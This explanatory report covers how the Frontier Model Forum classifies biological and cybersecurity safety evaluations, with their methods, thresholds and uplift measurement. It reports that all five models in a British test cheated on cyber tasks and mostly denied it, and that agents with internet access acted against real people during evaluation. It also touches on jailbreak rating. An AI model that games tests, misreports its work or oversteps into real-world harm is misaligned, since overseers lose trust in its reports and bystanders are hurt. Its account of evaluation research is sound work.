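# The Frontier Model Forum's classifications of biological and cybersecurity evaluations

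## The Frontier Model Forum and what dividing the work would mean

The Frontier Model Forum is a non-profit industry body through which six large AI developers (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) work on the most severe risks of their most advanced models. In December 2024 it published a set of named categories for classifying the tests that developers use to find out whether a model could help someone cause biological harm. In February 2026 it published a similar classification for cyberattacks, as one section of a longer technical report. Firms that sort their tests into the same categories could divide the testing among themselves, with each doing a part and relying on the others for the rest. They could also keep testing as before and use the shared categories only to describe their results.

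### The Forum and its members

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched the Forum on 26 July 2023. In a joint announcement, they promised research to enable "independent, standardized evaluations", with a strong early focus on a "public library of technical evaluations and benchmarks" (Anthropic, 2023). An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, usually scored automatically, that testers can repeat across models. The idea of sharing at least the work of building tests therefore dates from the Forum's launch. The Frontier Model Forum's *Publications*, a dated list that runs to the end of July 2026, does not include such a library.

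Amazon and Meta joined on 20 May 2024. The Forum's executive director, Chris Meserole (2026), named the same six members in *The AI Security Landscape*, his testimony to a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives on 4 June 2026. The only later hint of a change came in November 2026, when the Forum released a scale for rating jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting round a model's safeguards. Executives from five member firms supplied supporting statements, but none from Meta did. A missing statement is poor evidence that a firm has left, and the Frontier Model Forum's undated *Membership* page includes Meta.

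The Forum is a 501(c)(6) organisation, the US tax category for business associations. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission*, it does not lobby, and its members fund it through fees and have representatives on the board that oversees it. Its mandates are to identify best practices and support standards, to advance the science of AI safety and security, and to help industry, government, academia and civil society share information. The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report* (2025) gives operating revenue of $2 million for the 2024 financial year and $3 million for 2025, which would cover little of a testing programme for six firms. Four of the six board members the report lists head policy or global affairs at their companies. The technical discussion happens in working groups below the board.

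The Frontier Model Forum's *AI-Bio Workstream* seeks "shared understandings" of threat models, safety evaluations and mitigation measures, along with common approaches to thresholds. Its bi-monthly meetings of biosafety experts from inside and outside the firms informed the December 2024 classification and two later papers on reporting and on thresholds. The Forum's *AI-Cyber Workstream* has almost the same aims for cybersecurity and adds protocols for assessing what models can do, guidelines for responsible development, and "robust testing frameworks". Both workstreams call for greater coordination on best practice, but neither proposes that one firm run a test so that another doesn't have to.

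### What the Forum publishes, and whom it binds

The Forum mostly publishes issue briefs, which are short papers on a single topic. By the end of July 2026 it had listed eighteen of them, along with five technical reports and five public comments. The technical reports are longer and deal mainly with how firms can put their safety policies into practice. The public comments are submissions to government consultations. The biology classification is an issue brief with "Preliminary" in its title, but the cybersecurity classification has no brief of its own.

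None of these documents binds a member. To join, a firm must show that it can develop or deploy frontier models at scale. It must also publish guidelines for evaluating and mitigating their risks, have safety reviews that may delay or suspend a release, support outside research and evaluations, take part in the Forum's activities, and help pay for them for at least three years. A firm could ignore every issue brief on the list and still meet these conditions. In March 2025 the members signed an agreement on sharing information about threats, vulnerabilities and worrying capabilities, but Meserole described even that as voluntary.

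Three of the Forum's members may want something firmer. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a new safety standards body without government oversight and hope to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to unnamed sources in The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. The talks began before Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly urged AI companies to coordinate on testing and auditing, according to The Information's earlier report, *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. Amodei was presumably not satisfied with the Forum's coordination on testing, though the reports do not explain what the new body would do that the Forum does not.

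### Frameworks and thresholds

Developers test for dangerous capabilities largely because they have promised to act on the results. They make these promises in frontier AI frameworks, which are published policies for managing severe risks. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023, and the first such policy appeared that September. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) reports that sixteen companies agreed to publish frameworks when they signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and that four more signed later. By December 2025, twelve companies had published frameworks, including all six Forum members.

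A framework sets capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the developer has said it will add scrutiny or safeguards. In the version of OpenAI's framework that METR reviewed, for example, the company first writes a threat model, an account of how someone could use a model to cause severe harm. From this it derives a "High" threshold for biology, which a model crosses if it can give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. Testers then try to draw out the model's full ability with suitable prompts, tools and extra training, a process called elicitation. If they conclude that the model has crossed the threshold, OpenAI must not deploy it until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. At the higher "Critical" threshold, the safeguards must be in place while the model is still in development. Developers usually publish the results in a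 system card, a document released with the model that reports its safety tests.

Thresholds need not refer to capability. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), the technical report that contains the cybersecurity classification, distinguishes three other kinds:

- A compute threshold counts the computing power that went into training. It is easy to measure, but more computing power does not always mean more danger.
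- A risk threshold sets an unacceptable likelihood or severity of harm. It addresses the real concern directly, and nobody can yet estimate it reliably.
- An outcome threshold describes a specific scenario and asks how far the model would help bring it about. The difficulty lies in writing scenarios that are realistic and complete.

Capability thresholds are the usual choice for cyber risk because they track danger better than computing power does and are easier to measure than risk itself. The Forum also suggests a combined approach, in which developers use computing power as a first filter and then compare the new model with a reference model on benchmarks.

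Members' cyber thresholds have converged on two broad concerns, that a model could let people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks and that it could carry out an entire attack by itself. The details differ a good deal. Amazon's threshold concerns a "moderately skilled actor", with roughly an undergraduate's grasp of offensive operations, using a model to find valuable new vulnerabilities and automate their exploitation. Meta lists outcomes, including the automated compromise of a company-sized network with up-to-date defences. Google DeepMind considers whether a model gives high-impact attacks "sufficient uplift" to add expected harm at severe scale. Uplift is how much better people do a task with a model than without it. The Frontier Model Forum concedes that firms have no agreed measure of how much uplift is "significant", and warns that this subjectivity may make it hard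 to compare safety benchmarks across organisations.

That warning matters whenever firms share results. A firm tests a model to decide whether it has crossed the firm's own threshold. If another firm sets a different threshold, its result may be sound but not show whether the model has crossed the first firm's threshold.

Firms also revise their own frameworks. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which seven outside experts graded nine companies, found that developers were publishing fuller frameworks but that these had "weak teeth". Some lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who decides. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had each weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if a model came near a red line. The institute's mission of reducing large-scale risks from technology shapes its grades, but the changes to the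 pledges can be checked in published text. A firm that planned its testing around a partner's framework would be relying on a document the partner can revise.

California's Senate Bill 53 requires each large frontier developer to write, publish and comply with a framework for its own models, regardless of who ran the tests. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI asks signatories to define measurable tiers of risk.

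### What the firms could divide

Dividing testing work means that firms agree on who builds or runs which tests and rely on one another's results. If firms agree on a list of tasks but each does the whole list, they save no work. A firm that happens to skip a test another firm runs is not dividing the work either, because the firms did not agree to it.

Some parts of testing are much easier to share than others, and building the tests is probably the easiest. Experts have to write the questions or construct the practice network, which is slow and expensive, but the finished test can be used on any firm's model. The work also has to be repeated. Meserole told the subcommittee that many public cyber benchmarks were approaching saturation, when so many models score so highly that testers can no longer learn much about improvement from the results. He called for harder tests and a wider mix of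 them, including automated benchmarks, red-teaming (in which testers play the adversary) and studies of uplift. He did not propose who should supply each kind.

Each model still has to be tested separately, because Google cannot learn what its own model can do from Anthropic's result on a different one. The firms could divide the testing by specialism, with one team testing every firm's models for a particular danger. That team would need access to rivals' unreleased models, often with the safeguards off, because a maximal capability evaluation measures the most a model can do before the developer adds protections.

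Human baselines look more promising. In a controlled trial, researchers compare people who have an AI model with people who have only other resources, such as web search. The comparison group doesn't use the model, so in principle one firm could recruit it once and the other five could reuse its scores. However, the tasks, the participants' skills and the permitted resources would all have to match, and the frameworks that METR collected already differ on permitted resources. OpenAI's biology threshold measures help against the tools available in 2021, while Google DeepMind's uses a world without generative AI as its baseline. Reusing a comparison group from an earlier study also gives up random assignment, which is much of the reason for running a trial.

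Finally, firms could divide the risk areas. Assigning biology to one company and cybersecurity to another would conflict with the members' frameworks, since all six cover both. A finer split would be more workable. One firm might specialize in testing whether models help with viruses and another in testing whether they help with bacteria, provided that each could then run the other's tests on its own models or trust the other to run them.

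### How division would show

The clearest sign that firms had divided the work would be a published document naming which firm builds or runs which tests. Without one, firms could still have agreed in private, and they may have reasons to be discreet. Meserole asked for clearer guidance on what security information companies may share under antitrust law, which suggests that companies are unsure of the limits. But a private agreement that changed any firm's work should leave some evidence in system cards.

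One such trace would be an agreed difference in coverage, where one firm tests lightly what another tests thoroughly. Differences alone are weak evidence, since companies have different models, budgets and release dates. There would also have to be some sign that the firm with the gap knew of the other's work and relied on it. It would be better evidence if a firm cited another's result in place of its own test. Citing a rival's score for comparison is ordinary practice and would not count. Neither would running a benchmark that an outside group had built for everyone, although that does save the firms from building it themselves.

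If the classifications led firms to divide the work, their tests should overlap less after December 2024 in biology and after February 2026 in cybersecurity. The cybersecurity classification is less than ten months old, so an unchanged pattern there is weaker evidence against an effect than the same pattern in biology. A drop in overlap could also have other causes, because models, laws and the firms' own frameworks all changed in the same period.

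If the Forum produced only a common vocabulary, without dividing the work, firms would use the same category names, or names that translate easily, and each would report its own parallel tests under those headings. This would be consistent with everything the two workstreams set out to do, and it would have some value because outsiders could compare the firms' testing.

A common vocabulary can also make it easier for firms to divide the work. One example is the jailbreak scale of November 2026, which Ferreira (2026) reported on 10 November in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*. The Frontier Model Forum's *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* explains that assessors score a jailbreak on how much capability it unlocks, how wide a range of capabilities it unlocks, how easily an attacker could use it and how easily an attacker could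 discover it. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December 2026 and intends to check whether different assessors reach similar ratings. If they do, one firm could accept another's rating without repeating the assessment, though the scale does not require this or assign any firm a share of the work.

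## How the December 2024 briefs classify evaluations

The Frontier Model Forum published two issue briefs on classifying safety evaluations in December 2024, both dated the 20th in its list of publications. *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* covers any severe risk that developers test for before they release a model. *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* covers only biology.

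In both briefs, the Forum classifies tests by method, meaning how the tester runs the study. In the general brief, it also classifies them by objective, meaning why the developer runs the test. In the biology brief, it also classifies them by evaluation domain, meaning the knowledge, skill or outcome that a test measures. A biological test can therefore be classified in all three ways.

The briefs grew out of a series that the Frontier Model Forum began in July 2024 with *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*, for which it held interviews and workshops with safety experts at its member firms. For the general brief, the Forum drew on public literature and again on member experts. For the biology brief, it also consulted unnamed outside specialists in AI and biological research. The biology brief aims to "document and build a preliminary consensus" about current evaluations.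 This combines a description of current practice, which anyone can check against what firms do, with a proposal for shared terms, which succeeds only if firms adopt them. The Forum did not present its categories as complete, and it expected developers to need new kinds of tests that would fit none of them.

### Three methods

Benchmarks and red-teaming test the model itself, while controlled trials test people who use it.

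In biological evaluations, the term "benchmark" covers several kinds of test, including multiple-choice questions, tasks that a model must carry out as an agent, and harmful requests that it should refuse. Experts sometimes grade the answers.

In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) released one of the best-known question sets, with 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biological, chemical and computer security. The set cost more than $200,000 to develop, and at least two experts from different organisations checked every question. To avoid publishing dangerous information, the team asked about knowledge closely related to hazardous knowledge, so a score is only a proxy. A model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help with an attack, but one that scores well may still be unable to combine what it knows into a working sequence of steps.

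Red-team testers, usually human experts, adapt their approach to the model's answers. The Frontier Model Forum considers this a good way to discover risks that nobody listed in advance. Developers can then systematically measure how common a problem is and how well their safeguards deal with it. Red-teaming is weaker at showing whether a harmful answer would help anyone. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) criticizes the exercises for ending as soon as harmful content appears, and the reports for rarely including a comparison with what a motivated person could do using ordinary web search.

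Controlled trials provide that comparison, using tasks that participants do on a computer or in a laboratory. In its April 2025 technical report, *Frontier Capability Assessments*, the Frontier Model Forum describes such studies as extremely resource intensive and doubts that developers could run one for every model. These studies can also make an attack look easier than it is, because the organisers give participants a clear goal and sometimes the laboratory and materials that a real attacker would have to find.

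Naming the method removes a common ambiguity in the word "evals." *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) notes that people in the industry mostly use it to mean benchmarks, but some also use it for red-teaming and human studies. If a company reports reassuring results from its "biology evals" without saying which kind it ran, outsiders learn very little.

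### Three objectives

The general brief classifies evaluations by three objectives. The first two rows below follow the Frontier Model Forum's comparison. The Forum left uplift studies out of that comparison and did not specify when to conduct them, so the last row draws on its description of them elsewhere in the brief.

| Objective | When developers test | Main tools | What the result informs |
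|---|---|---|---|
| Maximal capability | Usually after instruction fine-tuning and before safeguards | Prompting, further fine-tuning and scaffolding | Which safeguards the model needs |
| Safeguard | After fine-tuning and safeguards, and again when the model, its tools or the surrounding system changes | Mainly prompting | Whether to deploy the model, and whether to add safeguards |
| Uplift | No set time | Usually a controlled trial | How much risk the model adds to what people could already do |

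Instruction fine-tuning trains a model to follow requests. Scaffolding is software that gives a model tools and organises its work over several steps.

The Frontier Model Forum advises developers to design maximal capability evaluations around a particular threat, such as a person misusing a model through its programming interface, or a thief who has the model's files but little data or computing power for retraining it. It advises against assuming an adversary with unlimited resources. Two firms could therefore both report a maximal capability evaluation even if one pushed its model much further than the other. According to the Forum, some developers keep a model version for these tests that rarely refuses requests, because ordinary safety training can hide abilities that an attacker could recover with a jailbreak or cheap fine-tuning.

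Safeguard evaluations measure what harmful help users can still get from a model with its protections in place. Some test for general weaknesses, such as a jailbreak that defeats every protection at once. Others test a single area, such as whether the model still withholds dangerous biological information.

Readers need the results of both kinds of test. Suppose that a model without safeguards correctly answers 80 of 100 hazardous questions, and that the finished product answers three. The first result shows that the model needs safeguards, and the second is evidence that they work. Someone who saw only the second could not tell whether the model had effective safeguards or simply lacked the knowledge. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, cites earlier findings that some developers gave results only for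 models with safeguards already applied.

Uplift studies are the most directly relevant to the members' biology thresholds, which mostly concern how much a model helps someone compared with other resources. The Frontier Model Forum suggests that, instead of running these studies before each release, developers may do better to run them periodically to check the risk from AI models in general. Developers could then apply the findings to representative models. Of all the kinds of test in the two briefs, uplift studies seem the best suited to being shared by several firms.

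### Four biological domains and six steps

The domains in the biology brief run roughly from ordinary science towards direct involvement in harm. Tests of scientific knowledge cover general biological facts and concepts. Tests of scientific reasoning cover multi-step research work, such as reviewing the literature or interpreting a figure. Tests of hazardous biological knowledge measure whether a model can supply the detailed knowledge needed for a particular step in creating a biological threat, including tacit knowledge, the practical know-how needed when a step goes wrong. Tests of automated processes measure whether the model can carry out such work itself, rather than explain it.

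Hazardous knowledge is the only domain that the Frontier Model Forum divides into six steps: ideation, design, acquisition, build, release and amplify. The amplify step changes an attack's effects on society but not its physical effects.

In a footnote, the Forum credits three earlier works. The first is OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), a controlled trial with five stages: ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release. The Forum combined magnification and formulation under "build". The second is the WMDP paper by Li and colleagues, which describes a process that starts with ideation, moves through a repeating cycle of design, build, test and learn, and ends with release. The third is a report by Nelson and Rose from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. In *Report launch*, they describe it as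 following the process from malicious intention to deliberate release.

The Forum borrowed "design" and "build" from the WMDP cycle but dropped "test" and "learn", so its steps form a linear sequence instead of a cycle. If an evaluation measures how well a model helps someone learn from a failed attempt, the tester has to classify it under whichever step failed. "Amplify" has no counterpart in OpenAI's stages or the WMDP chain.

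The Forum's line also starts later than some others. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) sets out a typical chain that begins with a person's irresponsible, misguided or malicious intention, before any biological idea. A classification of what models can do naturally leaves intention out, but Ackerman, Behlendorf and colleagues (2025), in *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models*, want benchmarks to cover the decision to attack, because access to a model may make people more confident of success and so more willing to try.

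The Forum's own *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds*, published in May 2025, departs from the six steps. It lists abilities that might show that a model has crossed the threshold for helping non-experts. The list covers ideas, acquisition, design and formulation, release, and autonomous research. It omits "amplify" and no longer gives "build" its own entry.

### A benchmark and a trial in the scheme

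ProtocolQA, a benchmark from the research organisation FutureHouse, tests whether a model can troubleshoot laboratory protocols. Its method is easy to classify, and its domain is probably scientific reasoning because the protocols come from ordinary biology. The Virology Capabilities Test, from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, also involves troubleshooting, but its subject is closer to hazardous knowledge.

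A benchmark has a fixed method and a fairly stable domain, but its objective depends on the run. If a developer runs ProtocolQA on a model without safeguards to help determine how capable it is, the run is a maximal capability evaluation. The developer could run the same questions on the finished product, but would learn little about its safeguards, because the questions are harmless and shouldn't be blocked.

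Two tests can share all three labels and still produce scores that aren't comparable. McCaslin and colleagues report that OpenAI rewrote ProtocolQA's multiple-choice questions as open-ended ones for its o3 model, to make the test harder and more realistic. The rewritten test belongs in the same categories as the original, but a model can rarely guess the right answer without multiple-choice options.

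For its January 2024 trial, OpenAI recruited 50 biology experts with doctorates and 50 student-level participants. It randomly gave half of each group only internet access and the other half both internet access and GPT-4. Participants completed one research task for each of the five stages, and graders who did not know which group an answer came from marked it out of ten. Under the Forum's scheme, the method is a controlled trial, the objective is uplift and the domain is hazardous biological knowledge. No task corresponded to the Forum's "design" or "amplify".

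In a smaller, hypothetical trial, 25 novices use web search and average 4.0 out of ten, while another 25 use web search and a model and average 5.5. Researchers calculate uplift by subtracting the first average from the second, which gives 1.5 points, or a relative improvement of 37.5% (1.5 ÷ 4.0).

Suppose the researchers regard a score of eight as worrying, and two people in the first group and five in the second reach it. The share rises from 8% to 20%, an increase of 12 percentage points, or two and a half times as many people. All these figures describe the same trial, and a company could truthfully publish any of them.

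Group size also affects how precisely uplift can be measured. If each group had 25 people and their scores had a standard deviation of two points, the 95% confidence interval for the 1.5-point uplift would run from about 0.4 to 2.6. OpenAI also had 25 experts in each group. It found an average gain in accuracy of 0.88 points for experts and 0.25 for students, neither of them statistically significant. With the same assumed standard deviation, the interval for the experts' gain would run from about −0.3 to 2.0, so the data would be compatible with a substantial benefit or with none.

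The measured uplift depends on the comparison group as well as the model. If a second firm gave its control group better resources and that group averaged 5.0, the uplift would fall to 0.5, even though the people with the model scored the same as before.

A benchmark score cannot replace this calculation. If a model scores 70% and human experts score 60%, the model has beaten the experts, but the scores don't measure how much better a person does with its help. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) gives Virology Capabilities Test scores of roughly 30%, 41% and 52% for models from 2024, 2025 and 2026. The evidence of uplift over the same years is much less clear, with no significant effect in 2024 and a "modest" one in 2026. These results shouldn't be read as a trend, because the 2025 entry in the uplift trials column is expert red-teaming, which is a different method.

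### Where the categories overlap

The Forum accepts that one evaluation may combine several methods or cover several domains. Using the same term for a method in one place and a purpose in another is more confusing than combining two methods in one test.

The briefs differ most clearly in how they classify uplift studies. In the general brief, the Frontier Model Forum lists them as an objective, alongside maximal capability and safeguard evaluations. The biology brief has no list of objectives, and in it the Forum describes uplift studies as a common use of controlled trials.

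Uplift can also overlap with the other two objectives. The state of the model determines whether a test is a maximal capability or a safeguard evaluation, whereas an uplift evaluation compares groups of people, so a single trial can involve all three. In OpenAI's trial, the experts used a research version of GPT-4 that answered risky biological questions without refusing, but the students did not. The experts' half was close to a maximal capability evaluation, and the students' half was closer to a safeguard evaluation. This difference makes it harder to tell why the experts gained more than the students. They may have gained more because they knew how to use the answers, or because their model gave fuller ones.

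Ackerman and colleagues define uplift differently, as how far a model outperforms another information tool, such as a search engine, on a set of tasks. Under that definition, a tester could look for uplift by comparing the outputs of two tools, without human participants.

Refusal tests fit two of the categories. In a refusal test, a developer sends a fixed set of harmful requests to a model and counts how many it declines. The test is a benchmark because anyone can repeat it on another model, and a safeguard evaluation because it measures protections. BioTIER is one example. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* reports that even the best-scoring open-weight model (one that anyone can download) refused fewer than half of the test's prompts on dangerous biological topics.

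The two labels are compatible because one describes a method and the other an objective. But the Frontier Model Forum lists safeguard evaluations as a type of benchmark in the biology brief, then later uses that name for some domain evaluations. It also describes red-teaming as a way to assess safeguards. A reader looking for safeguard evaluations only among the benchmarks would miss the red-teaming exercises.

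The boundary around automated processes is also unclear. SecureBio's *2025 in Review* describes ABLE, a benchmark of how well AI agents use specialised biological models. The agents used protein-design tools effectively but applied their knowledge inconsistently across a longer design task. ABLE's subject matter fits the "design" step, but it belongs to automated processes under the Forum's definitions, because the agent does the work itself. The automated processes domain is not divided into steps.

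Such overlaps do little harm when a developer is describing a test, because the developer can apply both labels. They would cause more trouble if firms used the categories to divide work among themselves. If one firm took "design" and another took "automated processes", both might build a test like ABLE, or each might leave it to the other.

### Later uses and criticisms

In March 2025, the Frontier Model Forum applied the method labels in its *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*. It recommended that public reports identify an evaluation as a benchmark, a red-team exercise or a controlled trial, but that the detailed methods of uplift studies stay within trusted networks or entirely private. Most outsiders may therefore learn nothing beyond the label about how a firm ran its trial.

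In its thresholds brief two months later, the Frontier Model Forum recommended benchmarks and representative laboratory tasks for testing autonomous research and harmful knowledge, and red-teaming by biosafety experts for testing ideation. It recommended uplift studies for testing whether a model helps non-experts troubleshoot protocols. These recommendations are more useful to someone planning tests than the December categories alone, which don't indicate which method suits which domain.

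Between those two briefs, the Frontier Model Forum had also introduced another way of sorting. *Frontier Capability Assessments* groups tests by the argument that a developer wants to make with them:

- In a relative capability assessment, the developer argues that a new model is no more capable than an older one that it already considers safe.
- A bottleneck assessment looks for a specific ability that experts think attackers currently lack. If the model cannot supply it, the obstacle remains.
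- For a threat simulation, testers act out a large part of an attack in safe conditions and measure how much the model helps.

The same benchmark could serve in either of the first two groups, so this grouping does not replace the December one, though it relates more closely to the decision a developer has to make.

Outside researchers have mostly used the briefs' classification of methods and paid less attention to the domains. McCaslin and colleagues cite the biology brief as a classification of current methods and limit their reporting standard to benchmarks. With advice from 23 experts, they listed what a reader needs to know about a result, including the number of questions, the exact version of the model, the safeguards active during the test, the elicitation techniques and the human scores used for comparison. The Forum's labels omit almost all of these details, most of which a firm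 would need to rely on another firm's result.

Ackerman and colleagues quote the Forum's definition of a benchmark and criticise existing benchmarks. They argue that large sets of unrelated questions can hide a concentrated danger. A model might fail three-quarters of a test, yet its correct answers to the rest might together give fairly complete instructions for one task. They also object that existing tests treat all attackers alike, although a small extremist cell and a state programme would want very different help. They point out that parts of an attack, such as choosing a target and avoiding detection, are not biological.

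Their own alternative starts from a hierarchy of attackers' activities, which they break into smaller and smaller tasks until they reach questions that someone might put to a model. So far they have done this only for bacteria. The criticisms apply to benchmarks such as WMDP, not to the Forum's categories, and the term "amplify" slightly addresses the last one. The point about attackers does expose a weakness in the Forum's scheme, because none of its three labels records whose abilities a test represents. The Forum advised developers to base maximal capability evaluations on a type of actor, so it clearly knew that this mattered, but it did not make the actor a category. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) uses the same three methods and asks evaluators to specify which actors they mean, so that others can compare results properly.

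A more fundamental objection concerns tacit knowledge, which the Forum includes in its domain of hazardous knowledge. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, published by the research institute RAND, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue that safety assessments give tacit knowledge too much weight. They say language models can put into words much of what a determined person needs for a technical project, so poor results on tests of tacit knowledge may create a false sense of security. They cite, among other evidence, a Norwegian extremist who managed complex chemical syntheses to build an explosive. His case gives reason to doubt that practical inexperience always stops an attacker, though success with explosives may not be a good predictor of success with pathogens.

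Models have also changed since 2024. The Forum wrote the biology brief about large language models, but AI agents can also use specialised biological software. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools*, which the Forum published in July 2026, warns that an agent and its software may together have abilities that testers would miss by examining each separately, and calls for evaluating the two together. "Automated processes" is the nearest of the original domains, but a tester who used that label would still have to specify which tools the agent could access. The Forum had listed no revised version of the biology classification by the end of July 2026.

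## How the 2026 report classifies cybersecurity evaluations

The Frontier Model Forum published its classification of cybersecurity evaluations fourteen months after the biology brief, as Section 2 of *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks*, dated 13 February 2026. Tests of AI agents dominate this classification, whereas agents fit awkwardly into the biology brief. The report's other sections cover threat models, thresholds and safeguards, so the Forum could connect its categories directly to the decisions that firms make. For biology, it made that connection only in a separate brief, almost five months after the classification.

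The Forum calls the scheme an "initial taxonomy" and sorts tests by method and by domain. It drew on discussions among experts at its member firms. Unlike the biology brief, the report does not mention consulting outside specialists. It also seems unclear how far the report describes practice and how far it gives advice. In the PDF, companies "should" set out the sequence of steps in an attack, while in the web version they "often" do.

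The Frontier Model Forum had not listed a separate brief on the cybersecurity classification by September 2026. The November 2026 jailbreak scale, which Ferreira compared to the CVSS system for rating software flaws, does not classify evaluations.

### Five methods

The five methods are capture-the-flag exercises, cyber ranges, benchmarks, red-teaming and controlled trials.

A capture-the-flag exercise is a security puzzle. Testers place an AI agent in an isolated practice system, give it hacking tools and set a task, such as finding a vulnerability or breaking a cipher. The agent succeeds if it retrieves a hidden string, the "flag", so scoring is simple. Testers can make the puzzles harder and see which stages of an attack the agent handles well.

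The Forum acknowledges that results are hard to compare between developers because firms have no standard way of eliciting a model's ability. Scores also depend on the number of attempts allowed. If a model has a 20% chance of solving a puzzle on each independent attempt, it has an 89% chance of solving it at least once in ten. Two firms with equally capable models could therefore report 20% and 89%.

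The Forum gives two more reasons for caution. The tester tells the agent exactly what to look for, whereas a real attacker often has to work that out. Solutions to many puzzles are also public, so a model may have seen them in training. Both problems make a model look more capable than it is, while poor elicitation makes it look less capable.

Scores can also rise quickly. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 27% on a capture-the-flag exercise in August 2025, and that its GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% that November. Irregular's *FrontierCyber* explains that a test that models have nearly mastered can still detect a drop in ability or compare smaller models. It is much less useful for finding the upper limit of the strongest models, which a firm needs to know when a model may be near a threshold.

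A cyber range is a simulated network in which an agent has to link many steps together. The agent might have to explore the network, break into one machine, gain wider permissions, move to other machines and reach a final objective without being noticed. Testers can score whether it reaches the objective or how far it gets. An agent that does well on separate puzzles can still fail on a cyber range. If it completed each step of a ten-step attack with 90% reliability and had no second chances, it would finish the whole attack about 35% of the time.

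Ranges have the same elicitation problems as capture-the-flag exercises, and the Forum adds that they may be unrealistic because they have no defenders. Some testers have since made ranges harder. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the AI Security Institute, a British government body, reported results from a range with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. The two models in the title solved it in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards. No model had completed the institute's earlier simulation of a small, weakly defended company network until April. Stronger controls address part of the Forum's objection, but they don't replace a security team that notices an intruder and responds.

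The 2026 report divides benchmarks into three kinds. For knowledge benchmarks, testers score a model's answers to questions about cybersecurity. For capability benchmarks, they give an agent practical tasks and measure how many it completes. Both kinds can become saturated or leak into training data. For safeguard evaluations, testers send potentially harmful requests and measure how the model responds. The Forum recommends a mix of requests that the model should refuse, answer in a limited way or answer in full, so a model that refused everything would do badly. The Forum expects these tests to stay useful for longer than capability benchmarks because they measure how well protections hold up rather than how capable the model is.

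Red-teaming and controlled trials work much as they do in biology, but with security experts and security tasks. The Forum gives no specific limits for either method here. *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks*, which the Forum published later, in July 2026, advises testers measuring uplift to establish what resources, expertise, time and tools a user would have without the model.

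Events since February have exposed two further problems with agent tests, one of which is cheating. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reported that all five models in a British test cheated on cyber tasks and that most did not admit it when asked. An automatic scorer that checks only for the flag would count a solution obtained by cheating as a success.

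Realistic tests also raise a containment problem. The Forum describes capture-the-flag environments as isolated and strictly controlled, but a realistic test may need the internet access an attacker would have. The AI Security Institute gave agents such access, and in a small number of runs the agents took action against real people. The institute paused its riskiest cyber tests. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that it tightened internet controls and introduced live monitoring before resuming most of its evaluations. Any firm that ran such tests for others would also have to manage this risk.

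The five methods overlap. A capture-the-flag exercise with fixed puzzles and automatic scoring also meets the Forum's definition of a benchmark. The Forum lists Cybench, a set of tasks, in a table of benchmarks and elsewhere labels it both a capture-the-flag exercise and a cyber range.

### Six skills and three points in development

The classification has one main domain, which the Forum calls "Cyber Operation Assistance": whether a model can help with a cyber operation and how much it knows about attacking. Under it, the Forum lists six skills that evaluations currently test:

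- Reconnaissance is gathering information about a target.
- Social engineering is deceiving people into weakening their own security, for example through phishing.
- Malicious code generation is writing software that does harm.
- Vulnerability discovery and exploitation is finding weaknesses in software or encryption and making use of them.
- Tool usage is operating common security programs and command lines to reach a goal.
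- Network operations means finding and exploiting weaknesses in a network, and moving through it.

The domains are not stages of an attack. An agent may use tools throughout an attack, and the Forum includes network reconnaissance under both network operations and reconnaissance. It refers firms to established schemes for attack sequences, such as the Cyber Kill Chain, which divides an attack into stages, and MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue of attackers' tactics and techniques. It recommends these schemes for threat modelling but does not use either to organise its domains.

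The six skills are also almost entirely offensive. The Forum notes that cyber ranges can test how well a model detects threats and responds to incidents, and that controlled trials can measure how much it helps security staff. A test of these defensive abilities would fit one of the five methods but none of the six skills.

Firms often run evaluations at three points: before they apply any safety measures, after they add safeguards, and as close to release as possible. The first test measures maximal capability and the second measures the safeguards, as in the general brief of December 2024. Firms test again close to release because further training may have made the model more capable since the earlier tests.

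### How results inform a decision

The Forum wants the tests to help firms judge whether a model has crossed one of the two common thresholds, for helping non-experts and for attacking autonomously. To gather evidence, it recommends the bottleneck assessments that it had described in April 2025. It names five tasks that attackers find hard and asks whether the model performs them significantly better than other available resources:

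- helping to plan an attack, for instance by collecting information about a target;
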